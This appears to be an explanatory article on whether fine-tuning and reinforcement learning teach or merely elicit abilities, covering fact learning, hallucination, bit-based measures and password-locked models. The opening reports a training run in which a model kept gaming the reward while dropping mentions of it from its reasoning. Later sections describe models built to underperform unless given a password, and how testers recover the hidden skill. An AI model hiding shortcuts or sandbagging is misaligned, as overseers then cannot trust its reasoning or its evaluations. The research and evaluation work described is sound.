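Uesato's and Lightman's teams also saw process supervision as safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. An assistant scored on users' eventual satisfaction might learn to influence what users want, but it would gain nothing from doing so if people scored each action instead. This argument requires the written reasoning to reflect how the model reaches its answer, and Uesato's team cautioned that it might not.

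When a reward depends on the wording of the reasoning, a model may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (gaming the reward instead of doing the task) reached the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts there were, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

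In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run, and penalising signs of cheating differs from marking whether an algebraic step is correct. Still, a process reward model also scores written reasoning, so a generator trained on its scores may learn to write steps that look right. People who read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour would then have less evidence to use. Checking only the final answer does not directly reward or penalise the wording of the reasoning, but it accepts faulty reasoning when the answer happens to be right.

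Process supervision is one way to get denser feedback when improving a model's capability on problems with checkable answers, but developers can often do without it by sampling more attempts. Step scores may require human labour, sampled continuations or access to a stronger model, and they carry the risk that the model learns to produce steps that score well rather than steps that are correct. They are hardest to replace when the result can't be checked, or when the model almost never succeeds, because more attempts then produce mostly failures.

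## Adding knowledge and skills the base model lacks

Extra attempts do not help a model that lacks a fact it needs. A model whose pretraining text ends in March 2023 cannot work out who had Spotify's most streamed song of that year, however well it reasons. Extra attempts may also fail when the model lacks a component skill, such as an operation it has never seen. In these cases training has to add the missing fact or skill, so they are the most direct test of the claim that fine-tuning only selects from what the model can already do.

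### Why one example does not teach a fact

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people so that their models could learn the answers only from the study's data. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on one six-sentence biography per person. After 540 passes over the biographies, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people. On average, the models correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the other half. Larger models, more passes and other fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

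The models had stored the facts in a form they could not use to answer the questions. With one biography per person, the employer always follows the same birth date, city and university, so a model can predict it from that whole passage without connecting it to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in the text. The classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time just after the name, barely better than guessing, but almost every time just before the employer appeared. A question about someone's employer includes the name but not the other details that come before the employer in the biography. The models did best on questions about birth dates, at 33%, which came directly after the name in every biography.

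Five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, raised accuracy to 96.6%, and the classifier could then read all six facts from the name alone. Varying the wording but not the order raised accuracy only to 41%. As with refusals that fit two rules equally well, training on more copies of the same text does not make the model more likely to learn the useful connection. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the others. Accuracy also improved when the researchers mixed the questions about half the people into training from the start, reaching 86.6% for the other half with a single biography each.

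### How much a model can store

In a later paper of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured stored knowledge in bits. Their invented birth dates have 67,200 possible values (200 years, 12 months and 28 days), so each takes $\log_2 67{,}200$, or about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

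That figure is extrapolated from much smaller models trained on clean, artificial facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the drop to a factor of two.

Capacity is therefore unlikely to limit a typical fine-tuning run. Ten thousand birth dates take 160,000 bits, or the capacity of about 80,000 parameters in a model that has billions. Too little repetition is a more likely limit, because two passes over an SFT dataset show the model most of the facts only twice, usually in the same words.

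### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first asked the base model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each set. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of facts from each class and tested them on other facts.

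| How often the base model recalled the training facts | All test questions: at best point | After 50 passes | Test facts it had always recalled: at best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. A likely reason is that it had to learn each unknown fact separately, whereas the known examples all taught it the same thing, how to answer this kind of question. In mixed datasets, test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

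Accuracy on other questions fell as the model learned the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line relation:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

$K$ is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $U$ is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the facts in the dataset are unknown, a model that learns only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that learns everything about 36.4%. In the experiment, accuracy with such a dataset fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, a drop of the same size.

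Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the damage. Replacing the answers in the unknown examples with "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions the model answered to 61.8%. But the model answered only 59% of the test questions, so the share of all test questions it got right fell from 43% to about 36%.

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model was learning to give answers with no basis in its knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues revise that explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts left out of training fell 15 points from a peak of 93%.

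To find out why learning new facts made a model less accurate on real places, researchers taught it which countries invented places are in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. If the model were learning to guess, or running out of capacity to store facts, both kinds of name should do similar harm. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by between 0 and 4.

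Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which the effect of one training step on an old fact is roughly

$$\Delta s = \eta \, a \, \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the change in the score of a possible answer to the old question, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $a$ depends on the answers involved. The last term measures the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes "Greece" more probable as the answer for Milan, but learning that a random code is in Greece hardly does. The results for partly realistic names fit this account. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for partly realistic names, and 10.3 for the most realistic names.

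Most of the damage is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Ordinary instruction data did less damage. After standard SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 below its starting level.

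These experiments count errors only on facts that the model used to get right. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied what a model writes when it may never have learned the answer. They split 3,468 ordinary demonstrations into individual claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B could recall each one before fine-tuning. The model could not recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. They rewrote the responses without those claims and compared a model trained on the new versions with one trained on the originals.

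When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original responses declined four times, and the evidence supported 36% of its claims. The model trained on the rewritten responses declined 252 times, and the evidence supported 56% of its claims. It made about half as many supported claims in total (2,561 compared with 5,061), so it became more cautious rather than better informed. Some of this caution may come from imitating refusals in the training data, because a rewritten response could be a refusal when too little of the original remained. However, Becker and colleagues reproduced the effect by varying only the share of known claims in otherwise identical data.

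Fine-tuning can clearly add facts, since no pretraining text could have placed Bergadena in Greece. So the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong about facts if it means that fine-tuning can only select from what the model learned in pretraining. But learning new facts does little to help a model answer questions about others. Even after 50 passes over facts it hadn't known, PaLM 2-S correctly answered only 3.2% of the other questions whose answers it hadn't known.

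### Reasoning with new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model can both repeat a new fact and use it. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One event was that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The direct question was who the artist is, and the two-step question was who the artist's father is. They compared the base model with a copy fine-tuned on 2,700 older questions, many of which required two steps. This training taught the copy to recall a relevant event and then reason from it.

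| How the model received the news | Base model: direct | Base model: two-step | After reasoning training: direct | After reasoning training: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Further training on the plain text | 35% | 16% | 34% | 39% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions and answers | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| In the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The two-step questions are the better test, because the direct questions were in the fine-tuning data. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model both absorb new facts and use them. The evidence that it helps a model use facts is good. When the event was in the prompt, so that neither model had to remember it, the model with reasoning training answered twice as many two-step questions as the other.

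The evidence that the reasoning-trained model absorbs facts better is weaker. Before seeing any news, it already scored 15 points higher than the base model on the two-step questions. Fine-tuning on the events then raised its score by 28 points and the base model's by 25. With only 100 questions, the three-point difference means little.

### Learning a collection of documents

Teaching a model a whole collection of documents takes far more text than the collection contains. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure questions. The base model answered 7% of the questions correctly. Training repeatedly on the articles raised this to 16%, training on paraphrases raised it to 26%, and training on generated questions and answers raised it to 48%. The best method reached 66%, which matched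 the base model's score with the articles in its prompt. In this method, a model proposed ways of studying each article, such as linking its facts or drawing analogies, and then wrote new text in each of those ways. Each generated dataset contained about 4 billion words, more than a million per test question, although the articles also contain many facts that the questions don't test.

Other researchers have also found that plain rephrasing soon stops helping. In *Continually self-improving AI*, training on 455 million tokens of generated text about relations between people, places and ideas in a small collection gave 80% of the gain from having the documents available during the test. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 265 stories, about 1.6 million tokens in total, to compare training on generated text with retrieval, in which a search finds relevant passages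 and adds them to the prompt. Neither generated questions nor generated documents alone matched retrieval, but an equal mixture of the two, scaled to 700 million tokens, let an 8-billion-parameter model beat retrieval by 2.6% in relative terms. The lead grew to 4.4% when each generated document also focused on a specific question.

The generated documents and the practice questions seem to teach the model different things. Adding practice questions about unrelated medical records to the generated documents also improved answers about the stories, so the questions must teach a behaviour, recalling what the documents contain, as well as facts. Larger models needed less text. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 102 times the original amount of text to match retrieval, while one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times. They extrapolated both figures from runs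 that went up to about 50 times.

When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, recall of the original facts fell sharply. They restored recall by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in a much larger amount of general pretraining text, which made the process more like mid-training than fine-tuning.

### Mid-training

Mid-training, which continues pretraining on selected text, usually uses tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Each of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token runs is about 2% the size of its pretraining data, but more than 100,000 times the size of LIMA's dataset. After pretraining the Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens, Poolside added two stages of 100 billion tokens each so the models could handle longer text. At this scale, developers can include many restatements of each fact and examples of each skill in many settings, along with enough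 general text to preserve the model's existing knowledge.

Mid-training also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Qu describes a study in which models that rarely checked their work, backtracked or set subgoals gained less from the same reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on text rich in these habits removed much of the disadvantage. In another study, Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning performed comparably to stronger Qwen models after reinforcement learning. A lack of such preparation may therefore explain why a Llama model gained so little from the sail problem.

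### How much prior exposure reinforcement learning needs

This is hard to test on released models, because outsiders rarely know everything in their training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) instead trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They controlled the number of arithmetic operations in each problem and its setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

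In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RLVR made the model more reliable on these but did not raise pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the conflicting pass@k findings, because the studies that found no new ability mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics and code.

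They then varied the share of pretraining text that used a second setting, always in problems with only two operations. When the share was zero or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model needed only the simplest problems in the second setting because it had learned longer solutions in the first. But 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million, over a hundred times the size of LIMA's dataset, and 0.1%, or 10 million, was not enough. The experiment doesn't show that the same percentage applies to larger models or natural text.

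Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of the budget for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using a smaller share for mid-training and the rest for reinforcement learning worked better, and beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

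Qu's experiment distinguishes between lacking a skill and being unable to combine skills already learned. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem combines F and G in a sequence of two to four operations. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded before and after the same reinforcement learning.

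| Demonstrations before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

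Reinforcement learning achieved nothing without any training on G. With training on both skills but no combined examples, it worked only for Gemma. Gemma's success seems to have depended on very rare correct attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning built on these successes until Gemma solved new problems in nearly half of its attempts, though it had previously solved none of them in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than select solutions that were already easy to find, but it still needed a first success to reward.

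In this experiment, models therefore needed at least enough exposure to succeed occasionally, and 100 combined examples were enough only for models that had already learned both operations. Models trained on G only within 300 combined examples still scored close to zero when asked to apply G by itself, although they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Testing skills one at a time can therefore miss abilities that reinforcement learning can build on.

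## Measuring in bits what fine-tuning adds

When researchers judge whether a model already had an ability by counting attempts or examples, the answer depends on how many they allow. In 2026, two groups proposed measures in bits instead. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes a model reach a given score. Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much generalizable information a particular training run adds to the model.

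### The shortest program that reaches a score

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring the answers. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

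$$C(T_\delta) = \min\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

For school word problems at 90% accuracy, this number is presumably very large, because the program has to understand English as well as do the arithmetic. A program with free use of a model's weights $\theta$, written $P_\theta$, can leave most of that work to the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

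The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

This definition puts training examples, adapters and prompts on a single scale, because a program can contain any of them. The researchers wrote Python programs of three kinds:

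- A data program stores compressed training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- An adapter program stores trained adapter weights, usually at 16 bits each.
- A prompt program stores a compressed prompt and leaves the weights alone.

The program's length includes the script and everything it stores, but not standard software libraries. The model compresses the stored text, so each text takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it. A 100-token solution takes 100 bits if the model assigns each token a probability of 0.5, and 332 bits if it assigns each one 0.1. Examples that resemble what the model would write anyway therefore add little to the program's length.

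Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter sizes of Olmo 3, using versions from before mid-training. With an empty prompt, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the larger Olmo's accuracy to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

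Most of the 4,358-bit program is probably code. The script of a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits by itself. The best short programs were mostly prompt programs, and if this one was too, its prompt took only about 650 bits. The choice of programming language also matters at this scale. It changes task complexity by at most a fixed amount, but if that amount were a few thousand bits, it would be as large as the whole measurement.

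A short program can still take a lot of supervision to produce, because only the finished program counts towards the length. An adapter trained on all 395,000 of the study's mathematics examples is no longer than one of the same size trained on ten.

The definition also offers a reply to Raghavendra and colleagues' objection that accuracy keeps rising long after the first few examples. A higher target score can require a longer program. The larger Olmo needed 4,358 bits to reach 72.2%, but about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph, to reach 78.4%. Even the longest programs did not improve much on that. A short program was therefore enough for most of the score, while the last six points required one about 275 times as long, which is compatible with both sides of the argument. But the researchers who proposed the definition decline to say how short a program, or how high a score,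 would count as superficial, so no measured curve could refute the hypothesis.

### Mathematics and instruction-following compared

The researchers also measured the length of the program each model needed to reach its best score on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints.

| Model before mid-training | Test | Best score | Program length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
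| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 million bits |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | IFEval | 68.5% | 25 million bits |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | GSM8K | 58.4% | 50 billion bits |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | IFEval | 49.6% | Somewhat over 10 million bits |

For Olmo, following instructions needed a program five times as long as the capability task did, so behaviour doesn't always take fewer bits to add than capability. This is less surprising if obeying several precise rules at once counts as a capability, but people who say behaviour is easier to teach than reasoning usually count instruction-following as behaviour.

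The comparison is rough because solving 67.6% of word problems and obeying 68.5% of rules are not necessarily equally hard. When trained from random weights, the Olmo model reached 26.6% on IFEval but only 1.1% on GSM8K, presumably because nonsense can satisfy a constraint such as using no commas.

The lengths are also only upper bounds, because no general method can find the shortest program and researchers can report only the shortest one they found. The published bound of 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 may be more than a thousand times too high. It is roughly the size of all the model's weights, 3 billion at 16 bits each, so this program stores a fully fine-tuned copy. In principle, a program could instead store the fine-tuning data, about 30 million bits, and repeat the training. Mathematics would then require only slightly more bits than instruction-following in SmolLM3.

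For the finished versions of both models, after SFT and the later stages, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose to 82.8%. The later stages had stored the necessary information in the weights, which a program can use without becoming longer. Part of this effect comes from training on similar material, since both developers included GSM8K and IFEval training data in those stages.

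### What one training run absorbs

EDL measures an actual training run rather than the best possible program. Donoway and colleagues derive it from a communication problem. Alice has $n$ questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which takes $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gave that answer a probability of $p$. Both then train on the answer, so their copies stay identical, and Alice uses the updated model to send the next one. The total cost is the description length of the answers:

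$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss in bits on example $i$, just before the model trains on it. Some of these bits convey how to do the task, while others convey details that no amount of training would make predictable, such as which of two equally good wordings an answer uses. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model $\theta^*$ would need for $n$ new answers, at an average of $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits each:

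$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Each term is the number of extra bits the model needed for an example because it had not yet finished learning. Further passes over the data don't increase the description length, but they can raise EDL by lowering the final test loss.

The following table works this out for two invented runs, a fast one and a slow one. Both use 4,000 examples.

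| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Course of the loss | Falls to 1 bit after two examples | Falls steadily over 4,000 examples |
| Final test loss | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Description length | 4,004 bits | About 8,000 bits |
| Cost of 4,000 new answers | 4,000 bits | 4,000 bits |
| EDL | 4 bits | About 4,000 bits |

The two runs have the same starting loss and the same final loss, but the slow one absorbs a thousand times as much information. Repeating the calculation with smaller datasets shows another difference.

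| EDL per example | 40 examples | 400 examples | 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run | 0.1 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Slow run | 0.01 bits | 0.1 bits | 1 bit |

The fast run spreads the same 4 bits over more and more examples. In the slow run, 400 examples lower the loss only to 2.8 bits, so the model has absorbed little of what there is to learn. Each additional example helps it make better use of the rest. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in EDL per example as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching. A single measurement can be misleading, since the fast run has the higher EDL per example at 40 examples.

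EDL is closely related to the length of a data program, which also encodes each example using the model's current predictions. But a data program has to store the questions as well as the answers, and its length includes the unpredictable details that EDL subtracts.

EDL also depends on the training settings. If a developer lowered the learning rate so that the fast run's loss fell after 200 examples instead of two, EDL would rise from 4 bits to 400 even though the starting model was the same. EDL values are therefore comparable only between runs with the same settings. Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning to later work.

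### One example, or five hundred

Several simplified models of learning show why some tasks produce a fast run and others a slow one. In the simplest, the learner starts with $m$ rules that it considers equally likely, and has to find out which one applies. If only one rule predicts the first answer the learner sees, it had given that answer a probability of $1/m$, so the answer takes $\log_2 m$ bits to encode. With 1,024 rules, the learner gets 10 bits from one example and can then answer every later question.

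Donoway and colleagues argue that even a yes-or-no label can provide many bits. This is true if the learner considered that label very unlikely, but a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average, so telling 1,024 rules apart would typically take at least ten labels. A single example is guaranteed to identify the right rule only if every rule predicts a different answer to it. A long written solution comes much closer to meeting that condition than a one-word answer does.

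For a pretrained model, the rules can be different ways of responding. It might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If these three kinds of reply are equally likely, a demonstration showing which one the user wants provides about 1.6 bits and teaches the model no arithmetic.

Learning an answer format can hide slower learning of the task. Suppose the slow run also has to learn a format that adds 2 bits to the loss on each of the first two examples. EDL per example then falls from about 0.4 bits with 10 examples to 0.06 with 126, before rising to 1 bit with 4,000. A researcher who stopped at 100 examples would see only the fall and might conclude that the model already had the ability. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

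Teaching is slow when a task has many separate parts. If each example shows one of $n$ equally common concepts at random, the expected number of examples needed to see them all is

$$n\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which grows roughly as $n \ln n$. For 100 concepts it comes to about 519. The first 100 examples cover about 63 concepts, and the last missing concept takes another 100 on average. EDL per example peaks at around 179 examples, when the model has seen about five-sixths of the concepts, and then falls as more of the examples repeat known material. A falling curve can therefore also mean that teaching is nearly complete.

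Real concepts vary in how common they are, and rare ones have little effect on EDL. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of inputs saves only 0.05 bits per example on average. Someone who cared only about that 1%, which might be a particular kind of dangerous request, could miss a large change by looking only at the average.

### Evidence from trained models

The companion study, *Bits That Count* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), applies EDL to real training runs on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction-following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often bring out a large part of its best performance. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude more information when the model had to be taught the ability.

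Donoway and colleagues report the opposite trends in EDL in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and in TinyStories-1B, whose name suggests it was trained on simple children's stories. When they shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero. The theory predicts this, because a random answer is as unpredictable after training as before, however long the model trains.

An experiment with multiplication is the best evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference. The researchers first taught a model to multiply using ordinary operator notation, then trained it on the target task. This preparation cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests the number of trained parameters as another possible way to distinguish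 teaching from elicitation.

### Where elicitation would end

In May 2026, Li and Liu proposed a different formal account, based on probabilities rather than bits. Many training methods reward good responses and penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Li and Liu call their account a free-energy perspective because the objective has the same form as a quantity in physics, which balances energy against disorder. The probabilities that best satisfy it are

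$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model's probability for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta$ at 1, training raises the probability of the right answer to 0.3%. With $\beta$ at 0.2 it reaches 13%, and at 0.1 it reaches 96%. A score can therefore jump even though training has only multiplied the probability of a response that the model already gave occasionally.

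SFT fits the same formula if responses count as highly rewarded when they are more common in the demonstrations than in the model's own output. The formula fails when the starting probability is zero, because multiplying zero always gives zero. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu instead distinguish four situations by how easily the model can reach a response in practice.

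| Position of the desired response | What training has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the model's output | Make it consistent | Keeping to a format or tone |
| Rare, but found by repeated sampling | Select the rare successes | A problem solved in 2% of attempts |
| Reachable only through a series of unlikely steps | Change the search, for instance with tools or rewards for partial progress | A long programming task |
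| Out of reach | Bring in new information or change the model | A fact from after pretraining |

Making a model's existing responses, even rare ones, more frequent is still elicitation. Reinforcement learning can go beyond elicitation, but reward alone is not enough, and the gain then comes from the search, tools or interaction that produce the successful attempts.

Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the model, the sampling settings, the test and the budget, and they offer no single way to measure what is within reach. Converting success rates into bits doesn't reveal a natural point where selection turns into teaching either. A solution that appears once in 100 attempts corresponds to 6.6 bits. One that appears once in 21,000 attempts, roughly the success rate from which reinforcement learning began to improve the model rapidly in Qu's experiment with Gemma, corresponds to about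 14.4 bits.

Another objection is that the formula treats each prompt separately. It describes how training on a prompt with a reward or a demonstration changes the probabilities for that prompt, but not how it affects the answers to others. The difference in the data and supervision needed for behaviours and capabilities depends largely on this effect, since one demonstration of a format can change thousands of other answers, while learning one new fact hardly helps the model learn the next. A single run can also combine elicitation and teaching, so one label for the whole run would hide the difference. Both may have happened in the mathematics runs by Raghavendra and colleagues, where only format errors levelled off early.

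### Models with hidden abilities

A more direct test is to hide an ability in a model and measure how much training is needed to restore it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to perform at their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model, one with 1 billion parameters in the case of mathematics and programming. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

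For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the model's performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a letter and harder to memorise. Choosing one of four letters provides at most 2 bits on average, while a solution of several hundred tokens can provide far more.

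The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but left them well below the level they reached with the password, however many solutions they were trained on. Good demonstrations in one subject also unlocked other subjects, even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

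Without good demonstrations, the researchers had to rely on rewards for correct answers. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds (32,000 in total) and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the ability to write code. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that was almost never right, which left few correct solutions to train on. The mathematical ability was still there, since one demonstration could bring it out. The amount of training needed to recover an ability therefore depends on the kind of feedback, and needing a lot doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

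Abilities hidden by these locks may be easier to recover than abilities hidden in other ways. The researchers had just fine-tuned the models to do the tasks well with the password, which probably kept those abilities accessible. In a separate experiment, they trained small models from scratch on an artificial task, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

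Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a stronger lock with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal representations. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. A modest amount of training can therefore recover an ability even when every prompt a tester tries has failed.

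### What a model could be made to do

These differences matter when a developer decides whether a model is safe to release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that estimates an upper limit for a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. To make this estimate, the developer might have testers stand in for people who would misuse the model. The estimate is sound only if the testers are at least as capable as those people. Testers who only write prompts could miss an ability that one demonstration would bring out, so their result would not be a safe limit for a model that outsiders can fine-tune.

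For someone who has a model's weights, how much training an ability takes matters more than whether the training elicits the ability or teaches it. Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as present only if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they note that this excludes abilities that fine-tuning could easily add. An ability that takes 50 examples to teach may be as dangerous as a hidden ability that takes one example to elicit.

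Methods also improve after release. Redwood Research notes that a developer who keeps the weights secure can repeat the evaluation as new techniques appear and respond to the results. A developer who publishes the weights can't take them back, so they would have to forecast the improvements before release.

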